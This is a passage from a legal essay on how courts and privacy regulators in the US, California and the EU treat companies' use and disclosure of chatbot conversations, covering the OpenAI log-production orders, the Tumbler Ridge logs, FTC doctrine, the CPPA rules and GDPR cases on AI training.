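The publishers then asked for the logs. They first proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations, later sought 120 million, and finally accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. OpenAI expected to search the sample and hand over only the relevant chats. In November 2025, Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million, with identifying details removed.

The sample she ordered covers December 2022 to November 2024 and excludes temporary chats, deleted chats and chats from Enterprise accounts, according to the law firm Anderson Kill. The publishers therefore did not receive conversations that users had deleted as part of this sample, even though the preservation order had overridden those deletions.

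OpenAI (2025) objected that removing names and contact details does not make a conversation public, because a person's finances or immigration status remain private even if nobody can tell whose they are. It also accused Wang of inconsistency, because she had refused to make the Times produce its own employees' chats with OpenAI's models. OpenAI proposed using search terms and word matching to find the relevant logs. The publishers estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations contained such material, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million if the sample were typical.

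Wang called users' privacy concerns sincere but found that producing the logs would place little burden on them. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports that she relied on the removal of identifying details and a protective order limiting who may see the logs. She also thought the other conversations were relevant, because OpenAI argues that its use of the articles is fair use and ordinary chats help show what people use ChatGPT for.

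Stein upheld the order for the whole sample on January 5, 2026, according to The National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026). He found that Wang had adequately explained why she wanted all the logs and did not have to explain why she rejected OpenAI's search proposal. In Heppner, Rakoff cited Stein's order to support the view that users lack substantial privacy interests in conversations they "voluntarily disclosed" to a platform that keeps them. This view resembles the third-party doctrine, which the Supreme Court declined to extend to location records later that year.

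The judges' safeguards were real, and letting lawyers read chats under a confidentiality order threatens privacy less than a public leak would. But OpenAI was right that de-identified chats can still be private, and Wang gave that point too little weight. The argument is also awkward for OpenAI, because the company relied on the same kind of protection when contractors read chats for Project Lily.

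### The Tumbler Ridge logs

A protective order keeps evidence among the parties, but documents filed in court are normally public. In February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without alerting the police, and she had opened another. Survivors, victims' families and the provincial government are suing the company.

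OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the court to seal the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs. On December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to seal them as a whole, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She ordered their release on December 8, except for conversations about explosives and other weapons. Media coverage had already made many of the exchanges public, and she held that OpenAI had not given specific, compelling reasons that outweighed the public's interest in access.

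OpenAI had cited British Columbia's privacy law and the continuing police investigation, but the province opposed sealing and the police had not asked for it. The company also relied on the Stored Communications Act, a US law that limits when providers can disclose users' electronic communications. Corley found that OpenAI had failed to show that the Act applies to ChatGPT. This finding may matter more to other users than the release itself, because if judges conclude that the Act does not cover chatbots, their users will lack a protection that people have for email.

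The plaintiffs had also asked to redact possible sexual content involving a minor. Corley refused because ChatGPT's responses to someone who identified herself as a minor with mental health problems are central to the lawsuits. A judge will find it hard to keep chats secret when the claim is about what the chatbot wrote.

### Proposals for an AI privilege

Altman has urged lawmakers to create a legal privilege for conversations with AI. The reasoning behind existing privileges partly supports him, since patients and clients need to speak freely to get good help, and many people now seek similar help from chatbots. The judge in *Morgan* observed that these products simulate empathy and encourage intimate disclosure. People who cannot afford a lawyer or therapist would benefit most from such a privilege.

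Ira Robbins, a law professor, argues against a privilege for AI chats in an essay that Rakoff quoted. Recognised privileges depend on "a trusting human relationship" with a professional, such as a lawyer, who owes duties to the client and can face discipline, whereas a chatbot has no licence that could be revoked. Privilege also deprives courts of evidence, which could benefit an AI company as much as its users. A broad privilege might have kept the Tumbler Ridge families from seeing how ChatGPT responded to the shooter, though lawmakers could write an exception for lawsuits against the company.

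A privilege would also restrict only what courts can demand. OpenAI could still train on a conversation, show it to contractors or use it to choose ads. Doctors and lawyers must also protect confidentiality outside court, so lawmakers could reasonably require AI companies to accept similar duties before making their users' chats privileged. Companies that rely on consumer chats for training might then be less keen on the proposal.

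Curl and Kshirsagar prefer a smaller change. They would have judges ask whether a client prepared the material for a lawyer, whether it reveals privileged communications, and whether the client took reasonable steps to keep it confidential. They would leave companies' use of data to consumer protection law. Their test would help someone who uses a chatbot to organise records for her lawyer, but Marta had no lawyer when she described her tremor, so she would still have to rely on a judge to limit how much her employer could see.

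## When do regulators treat a disclosed practice as unlawful?

Regulators can act against a disclosed practice if the company put the disclosure where people were unlikely to see it. In California and the European Union, they can sometimes act even if people did see it. Under American federal law, regulators mainly consider whether the company misled or harmed people. California regulators also consider whether a use fits what people reasonably expect, and European law requires a legal justification for any use of personal data, even if the company discloses it openly. Regulators do not have to assemble a class of users or show that anyone accepted a contract.

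### Deception and unfairness

The FTC's power over privacy comes mainly from the ban on unfair or deceptive practices, and the agency tests for unfairness and deception separately. A statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The agency does not have to prove intent to mislead. It considers the overall impression, so an accurate sentence in small print may not correct a misleading headline.

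A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh that injury. Disclosure matters less here, because a company can be honest about a harmful practice. Disclosure still helps the company, because people who know about a practice have a better chance of avoiding it.

Regulators would have difficulty showing that ordinary training on chats is unfair. The injury to any one user is usually small, an opt-out lets people avoid most of it, and better models benefit consumers. A deception claim is more promising, particularly against a company that calls chats private or offers a switch that stops less than its label suggests. The FTC's warnings about quiet changes to existing users' terms also rely on the unfairness and deception tests.

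### Sears and the licence agreement

The FTC's 2009 case against the retailer Sears is a clear example of a disclosure that failed. Sears paid customers $10 to install software that it said would track their "online browsing". According to the FTC's *Someone to Watch Over Me?*, the software monitored almost all internet use on the computer, including online banking, prescription records, video rentals, and the sender, recipient and subject of web-based emails.

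Sears had disclosed the tracking, but the full description appeared only in a lengthy privacy statement and licence agreement. Hunton's *Sears Settles FTC Enforcement Action Regarding Consumer Tracking* reports that the FTC accepted that the software worked "substantially as described" in that document. The agency argued that failing to tell people properly was deceptive because the extent of the tracking would have mattered to them when deciding whether to install the software. A commentary on the legal site Mondaq described the FTC's action against a company that "had fully disclosed" its practices as the most striking feature of the case.

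Sears agreed to stop collecting the data and destroy what it had. The FTC (2009) required it to describe any future tracking before installation, separately from any licence agreement, and to disclose whether a third party would use the data. The commissioners approved the case 4–0. Sears admitted no wrongdoing and no court ruled on the FTC's theory, so the case is a good guide to what the agency may pursue but weaker authority on what a court would decide.

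Chatbots only partly resemble the Sears case, because people who type a message know that the company receives it, while Sears customers had no reason to think that a shop could see their prescriptions. The closest match is a practice hidden behind a user's own action, such as OpenAI's use of a whole conversation for training after the user clicks the thumbs-up button. Human review is a weaker match because OpenAI never described it as something milder at the moment users typed, though its references to "private" conversations came close.

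In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, among them OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions, including how the companies use and share personal information from conversations. The orders were part of a study and did not accuse any company of breaking the law.

### California's expectations test, applied to training

Under the California CPPA regulations described earlier, a business needs consent for purposes that are neither expected nor compatible with the context of collection, even if it has misled no one. Consumers must generally be able to withdraw that consent at any time. The current version of the regulations took effect on January 1, 2026.

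The agency's examples involve shops, phone apps and cloud storage, but no chatbots. The table applies the agency's five factors to a company that wants to train on Marta's message about her tremor.

| Factor | For the company | Against the company |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship with the consumer | Marta chose an AI product, and many people know that AI learns from data | She came for advice, not to help build a model |
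| Type, nature and amount of information | Most chats are mundane | Hers concerns her health and her job, and the company may hold years of chats |
| Source and method | She typed the message into the product that it will improve | The same model may run other products, which the CPPA says consumers may not expect |
| Disclosures | A sentence on the sign-up screen would shape what she expects | "Improve our services" in a policy would do little |
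| Other companies' involvement | None, if the company does the training itself | Contractors who annotate chats are invisible to her |

Training the next version of the same chatbot on users' chats, after a prominent notice, would probably pass the test. The case is much weaker if the only notice is a vague sentence in the policy, or if the company uses the chats to develop something unrelated. Human review is also a problem under the factor about other companies. The CPPA notes that consumers expect an online shop to give their address to a delivery firm, because its role is obvious, but may not expect disclosure to a service provider whose role they can't see.

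A company whose purpose passes the test must still use only the information that is reasonably necessary and proportionate to that purpose. The CPPA considers the minimum information the purpose requires, the possible harm to consumers, and safeguards such as encryption or automatic deletion. A chatbot company would have to explain why it needs conversations about health. It could plausibly answer that a model learns to handle medical questions from medical conversations, but it would also have to justify keeping them for up to five years.

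The state separately requires businesses to give notice when or before they collect information. The notice must include the business's purposes and how long it intends to keep each category of information, or the criteria it uses to decide. If the business provides the notice through a link, the link must lead directly to the relevant part of the privacy policy. A business that does not give the notice may not collect the information. The placement rules are strict, but a business can still be vague about how long it keeps information, since it can give criteria instead of a number.

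California's special protection for sensitive information covers the contents of people's emails and text messages unless the business is the intended recipient. A chatbot company is normally the intended recipient of a chat, so this category normally excludes chats. Marta's message would still qualify if the company collected and analysed it as information about her health, but someone asking a chatbot about a family quarrel might have no such protection.

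### Healthline

California has enforced its purpose rule against Healthline, a website that publishes articles about medical conditions. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, accused it of giving advertisers data that included the titles of articles people had read. Some titles suggested that the reader already had a particular diagnosis.

California Attorney General Bonta announced a $1.55 million settlement with Healthline on July 1, 2025, the largest until then under the state's privacy law. Kelley Drye's *California AG focuses on contracts, opt-outs, and consumer disclosures in Healthline settlement* (2025) lists three alleged violations of that law: Healthline ignored opt-outs, breached the purpose limitation principle and left required protections out of its contracts with other companies. Inside Privacy explains that Healthline allegedly kept sending identifying data to advertising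 partners after readers had opted out. Goodwin's *CA AG’s $1.55M Healthline Settlement* (2025), which dates the final settlement to July 28, reports that Bonta also alleged deceptive conduct under a broader consumer law.

The law firm Fenwick reports that the settlement requires Healthline to make its opt-outs work, review its contracts and report to the attorney general every year for three years. For chatbot companies, the purpose claim matters most, because a better opt-out would not necessarily have resolved it. Chats reveal far more than article titles. Someone may read about a disease out of curiosity, whereas Marta wrote that her own hand trembles. A company that let advertisers see or infer this would take a greater legal risk than one that used her message only for training.

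The settlement leaves some uncertainty about how far the principle goes. Bonta did not have to prove the purpose claim at trial, and he brought it alongside a claim about a broken opt-out, which would have been a violation anyway.

### Rules on dark patterns

California also regulates how companies ask for consent. The CPPA requires "symmetry in choice", meaning that the more private option must be at least as quick and easy to choose as the less private one. A banner that offers "Accept All" and "More Information" fails because accepting takes one step and refusing takes several. So does a "yes" button that is larger or more eye-catching than the "no" button. A switch labelled only "on" or "off" also fails, unless the company adds words that make the choice clear.

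Neither closing a pop-up nor staying silent counts as consent. A business may not bundle an unexpected use of data with one that the service needs, so an app that finds cheap petrol cannot require people to accept the sale of their location. Agreement that a company obtains through a dark pattern is void as consent. The company's intentions are relevant but not decisive. If it knows that a screen misleads people and leaves it in place, the screen is still a dark pattern.

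The CPPA enforced the symmetry rule against the carmaker Honda in one of the two 2025 settlements that Kelley Drye mentions. People could accept advertising cookies on Honda's website in one step but needed two to refuse them.

Anthropic's 2025 pop-up had a prominent "Accept" button and a small training switch that was already on, so it would probably not meet the rules on dark patterns. But the CPPA applies those rules to consent and to requests people have a legal right to make. If training on chats fits users' reasonable expectations, Anthropic did not need consent under California law, and flaws in how it asked may not matter. The rules on dark patterns therefore apply fully only to a company that fails the five-factor test of reasonable expectations.

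### What European law requires besides disclosure

The GDPR requires companies to tell people more than the purposes, legal basis and recipients mentioned earlier. Under Article 13, a company that collects data directly from someone must also tell them what rights they have and how long it will keep the data, or how it will decide how long. Article 12 requires this information to be concise, transparent and easily accessible.

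Article 14 covers people whose data a company got from somebody else, such as Marta's supervisor. The company must tell them within a month unless this would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. A chatbot company could hardly trace everyone its users mention, so the supervisor will almost certainly not be told.

A company that meets all these duties still needs one of the GDPR's six legal bases, such as consent, a contract or legitimate interests. If it trains on chats by default, it has not obtained consent, because the GDPR requires an active choice, so it will usually rely on legitimate interests. It must satisfy three conditions:

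- it has a lawful, clearly stated and real interest;
- it needs the personal data to pursue that interest, and no less intrusive method would work as well;
- the interests and rights of the people concerned do not override its own.

Reasonable expectations are part of the last condition. According to Recital 47, an explanatory passage at the start of the GDPR, people's interests may override the company's if those people do not reasonably expect the use. The relevant expectations are those at the time and in the context of data collection, so a notice that comes years later is of limited help.

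### Meta v Bundeskartellamt

The leading judgment began as a competition case. In 2019 Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, objected to Meta combining people's Facebook accounts with data from its other services and from outside websites and apps, a practice Meta had described in its terms. In July 2023 the EU's highest court, the CJEU, explained which legal bases could justify the practice.

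The judges ruled that Meta could not rely on a contract merely because its terms mentioned the practice. The practice had to be objectively indispensable to the service users had signed up for. The judges doubted that personalised content met this standard, since a social network can work without it.

Legitimate interests did not justify personalised advertising either. The judges held that Facebook users cannot reasonably expect the company to use their data for such advertising without their consent, even though the service is free. They were more cautious about product improvement, the justification closest to AI training. It can be a legitimate interest, but they doubted that it could outweigh users' rights here, especially children's, given the amount of data, the effect on users and users' inability to reasonably expect the practice.

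A chatbot company could fairly answer that Meta had followed people across the internet, whereas it would use only what people typed into its own product. That difference is important, but it helps less with sensitive data, which Article 9 of the GDPR protects separately. A company may not process health data or certain other kinds of sensitive data without an exception, such as the person's explicit consent. The judges held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, the prohibition applies to the whole set if it contains even one sensitive item. Chat logs are a natural example, since a question about a tremor may follow a request for a recipe.

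An exception covers data that people have clearly made public. According to *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement* (2023), a summary by the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA), clicking a "Like" or "Share" button counts only if the user explicitly chose beforehand to make the information available to an unlimited number of people. Private chats clearly fall outside the exception. People who posted medical questions to Meta AI's public feed by mistake would have a good argument that their posts do too.

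Max Schrems, who founded the privacy group noyb, took the judgment to mean that Meta could not get around the GDPR by adding a few clauses to its terms. This is a fair summary of the judgment on contracts.

### The opinion on AI models

The GDPR's national regulators coordinate through the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which adopted Opinion 28/2024 on AI models in December 2024. The Irish regulator, which supervises Meta in Europe, had requested it. The EDPB (2024) confirmed that a company may rely on legitimate interests to develop and run an AI model, and said that developing a conversational agent, for example, could qualify as such an interest.

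The Board then asked what users can expect. Because people may struggle to understand the many ways a company could use a model, what the company tells them is relevant. But meeting the GDPR's transparency requirements is "not sufficient in itself", and a mention of training in a privacy policy does not necessarily mean people can reasonably expect it. Regulators should also consider whether the data was public, the person's relationship with the company, the nature of the service, its privacy settings and the model's possible later uses.

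Some of these points favour chatbot companies, which have a direct relationship with their users and can easily tell them about training, whereas a company that copies websites cannot. The Board also distinguishes between adapting answers to one user and changing the service for everybody. Marta might expect the chatbot to remember her tremor while she uses it without expecting her message to improve the answers that strangers get.

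If the balance goes against a company, it may be able to restore it with safeguards that go beyond what the law already requires. The Board's examples include:

- replacing names and email addresses with invented ones;
- leaving a reasonable time between collecting data and training on it, so that people can object;
- offering an unconditional opt-out before training starts;
- honouring requests for deletion that the GDPR would let the company refuse;
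- telling people by email or media campaigns.

The opt-out the Board describes is more generous than the GDPR's ordinary right to object, which requires people to give grounds relating to their own situation. ChatGPT's switch also requires no reasons, so it comes close to the Board's version for new chats. It helps less if someone finds it a year after signing up, because OpenAI's promise doesn't cover earlier conversations.

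According to the opinion, a regulator could also order a company that trained a model unlawfully to erase part of the dataset, the whole dataset or the model itself, if the order is proportionate. By contrast, the American judge in the Rodriguez case refused to order Google to destroy anything.

### The Cologne ruling

A German court soon considered how Meta had applied the Board's opinion. Meta had announced in June 2024 that it would train its AI on European users' public posts, then postponed the plan after regulators and consumer groups objected. In April 2025 it set a new start date of May 27. By then, on the Irish regulator's recommendations, it had added a right to object and taken steps to de-identify the training data. The regulator did not forbid the training but asked Meta to report in October on whether the measures were working.

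The consumer association for North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an emergency order against Meta's AI training. It argued that Meta had not shown that it needed the data, and that the training would breach the ban on processing sensitive data. Meta replied that a less intrusive method would not work as well, in particular for teaching its AI about regional customs.

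On May 23, 2025, the judges refused the order. After the brief review that emergency proceedings allow, they concluded that Meta could rely on legitimate interests. They also held that putting Facebook and Instagram posts into one training set did not break a separate EU rule against large platforms combining data, because Meta was not deliberately linking a person's accounts on the two services. The judges acknowledged that some German scholars disagree, and said they could not refer the question to the CJEU in emergency proceedings.

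The law firm Freshfields (2025) found the decision convincing. Another firm, Taylor Wessing (2025), thinks it contains important guidance for any company that wants to train on customer data, but that is too broad for chatbots because the case concerned material that adults had posted publicly. Meta also planned to train on people's conversations with its AI, but the association limited its request to public posts, so the judges never decided whether training on conversations was lawful. Under the Board's approach, whether data was public is relevant to what people can expect, and messages to a chatbot are very different from public posts. The ruling is still useful evidence that a company can pass the legitimate interests test by announcing its plans early and letting people object.

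### The Italian fine on OpenAI

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned ChatGPT in March 2023, days after a data breach. It lifted the ban in April on conditions that included a public information campaign. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered the company to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media.

According to the Tribunale di Roma (2026), Rome's civil court, the Garante found that OpenAI began using personal data for training without first identifying a legal basis, and that its privacy policy was inadequate. The Garante also faulted the company for failing to report the breach, check users' ages or carry out the earlier campaign. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) called the decision one of the most significant actions against OpenAI. Constantin reports that €9 million of the fine was for using data without an adequate legal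 basis.

On March 18, 2026, the Rome court annulled the whole decision because the wrong regulator had made it. When a company has its EU base in one country, that country's regulator normally leads cases that affect people in several EU countries. The Irish regulator formally recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's EU base on February 15, 2024, about three weeks after the Garante opened its case.

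The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that were complete before that date, and it had sent Ireland only the continuing ones. Judge Damiana Colla rejected the distinction and held that a regulator keeps its authority over such a case only if it has already reached a final decision. The Garante did not do so until November, so it should have sent everything to Ireland, as other national regulators had done.

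The Court of Rome annulled the Garante's order against OpenAI without deciding whether the company had a legal basis for training or whether its privacy policy was adequate. Advant Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) describes the result as a procedural defeat that amounts in practice to a defeat on the merits. That is true financially, but the Garante's criticisms of OpenAI have been neither confirmed nor refuted. WSGR's *OpenAI Prevails in Landmark Italian AI and GDPR Enforcement Case* (2026) notes that the criticisms concerned ChatGPT's early days, so even if they were correct, they would be weak evidence about OpenAI's current policy.

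Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) gives the tally as "One Fine, Zero Survivors". That leaves out the Garante's 2025 fine of €5 million against Luka, maker of the companion chatbot Replika. Even with that fine included, European regulators have imposed few penalties on chatbot companies for how they use conversations.

### Telling users about contractors

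In September 2025 the CJEU ruled in a case that affects human review. The EU's Single Resolution Board, which deals with failing banks, had collected comments from a bank's shareholders and creditors, replaced their names with codes, and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Its privacy notice had not listed Deloitte as a recipient. The Board argued that the comments were not personal data in Deloitte's hands because Deloitte couldn't identify who had written them.

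The judges held that this did not excuse the omission. Constantin explains that the duty to inform applies when an organisation collects data, and that courts must assess that duty from the organisation's point of view, not the recipient's. The judges decided the case under the privacy rules for EU institutions, but the GDPR's rule on recipients has much the same wording.

OpenAI therefore can't answer European complaints about Project Lily by pointing out that the contractors saw no usernames. Removing the names protects users, but OpenAI could identify them when it collected the chats, so it had to tell them then who might receive their data.

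The ruling probably does not require much detail. The GDPR allows a company to name categories of recipients, so "service providers who annotate conversations" might be enough. OpenAI can say that it disclosed this on its help page about consumer data, but Cornelißen found nothing about human readers in the European privacy policy, so a regulator would have to decide whether the disclosure was easily accessible to users. The ruling also barely covers review by a company's own employees, who do not generally count as recipients. A company that brought the work in-house would have less to disclose under the ruling, even though strangers would still be reading users' chats.

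### Can clear disclosure alone make a surprising use lawful?

Clear disclosure is often enough under American federal law, but not in Europe. California is in between.

| Rule | Is prominent disclosure enough? | What else the company may need |
|---|---|---|
| FTC, deception | Usually | No contradictory statements elsewhere |
| FTC, unfairness | Not always | A harm that people can avoid or that the benefits outweigh |
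| California's expectations test | No; it is one of five factors | A compatible, proportionate purpose, or separate consent |
| GDPR | No | A legal basis, and an exception for sensitive data |

If a company showed every new user the short notice drafted earlier, which discloses both training and human review, the FTC would have little left to call deceptive. In California, the notice would considerably improve the company's position on training, but the company would probably still need separate consent to use Marta's tremor to choose ads. In Europe, the company would have met part of its duty to inform her, but it would still have to show that it needed her message, that her interests did not override its own, and that an exception allowed it to use health data.

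The difference is smaller than it seems, because a notice that people read makes a use less surprising. But companies could then define expectations by announcing whatever they plan to do. The Board guards against this by not accepting a privacy policy as proof of what people expect, and the CPPA does so by considering disclosure alongside the company's relationship with the consumer and the type of data. The FTC's deception test has no such safeguard because it covers only whether people were misled.

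European law is stricter in principle, but it has affected chatbot companies less than that suggests. The fine on OpenAI no longer stands, while the far larger Rodriguez verdict against Google, from a private lawsuit, remains in place pending appeal.

### Companies' objections

American companies' main complaint about the FTC is that it makes policy through settlements. Sears had described its software in a document that customers agreed to, but its settlement required it to destroy the data even though no court had ruled on how prominent a disclosure must be. The complaint has some force, but the lesson of the case is simple to follow, since a company only has to disclose the surprising part of a practice on the screen where people make the choice.

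California's chamber of commerce, CalChamber (2025), argued that the CPPA's draft rules on automated decisions exceeded the agency's powers and turned a limited privacy law into broad regulation of AI. It was not objecting to the expectations test, but companies could reasonably do so, because the test's five factors have no fixed weights and the results are hard to predict. A company that wants certainty can ask for consent, though it would probably get far fewer chats to train on.

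Truth on the Market's *The CJEU's Decision in Meta's Competition Case* (2023) objects that the EU's Court of Justice did not justify its claim that users of a free service cannot reasonably expect it to use data from other companies for personalised ads. The claim is doubtful if it is about what people predict, since ads have paid for free websites for decades. It is easier to defend if it is about what people are entitled to expect, but the judges did not say which they meant.

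Other lawyers want clearer guidance. Jameson, Kowalczuk-Pakula and colleagues write in *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models* that organisations welcomed the Board's confirmation that legitimate interests can justify AI development, but that its opinion only partly provided the practical solutions they had hoped for. A company that follows every suggestion in the opinion still can't be sure that its training is lawful, because the Board left that decision to national regulators, case by case.

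### The EU's proposal on AI training

The European Commission responded to such complaints in November 2025 by proposing amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. One would state in the GDPR that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI, unless another law requires consent or people's interests override the company's. In return, companies would have to be more open with people and give them an unconditional right to object. The amendments will become law only if the European Parliament and the member states' governments agree on a text.

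The right to object would benefit chatbot users, because they could refuse training without giving reasons. The balancing test would remain, and a company could still fail it by training on data in a way nobody expected. But companies would start from a much stronger position than they have under the Board's opinion.

Another amendment would allow some sensitive data to remain in AI training sets. A company would have to try to avoid collecting such data and remove any it found. If removal took disproportionate effort, the company would instead have to keep the data out of the model's answers. This rule suits data copied from the web, where medical details may turn up by accident, but it fits chats badly because people tell chatbots about their health on purpose and companies know this.
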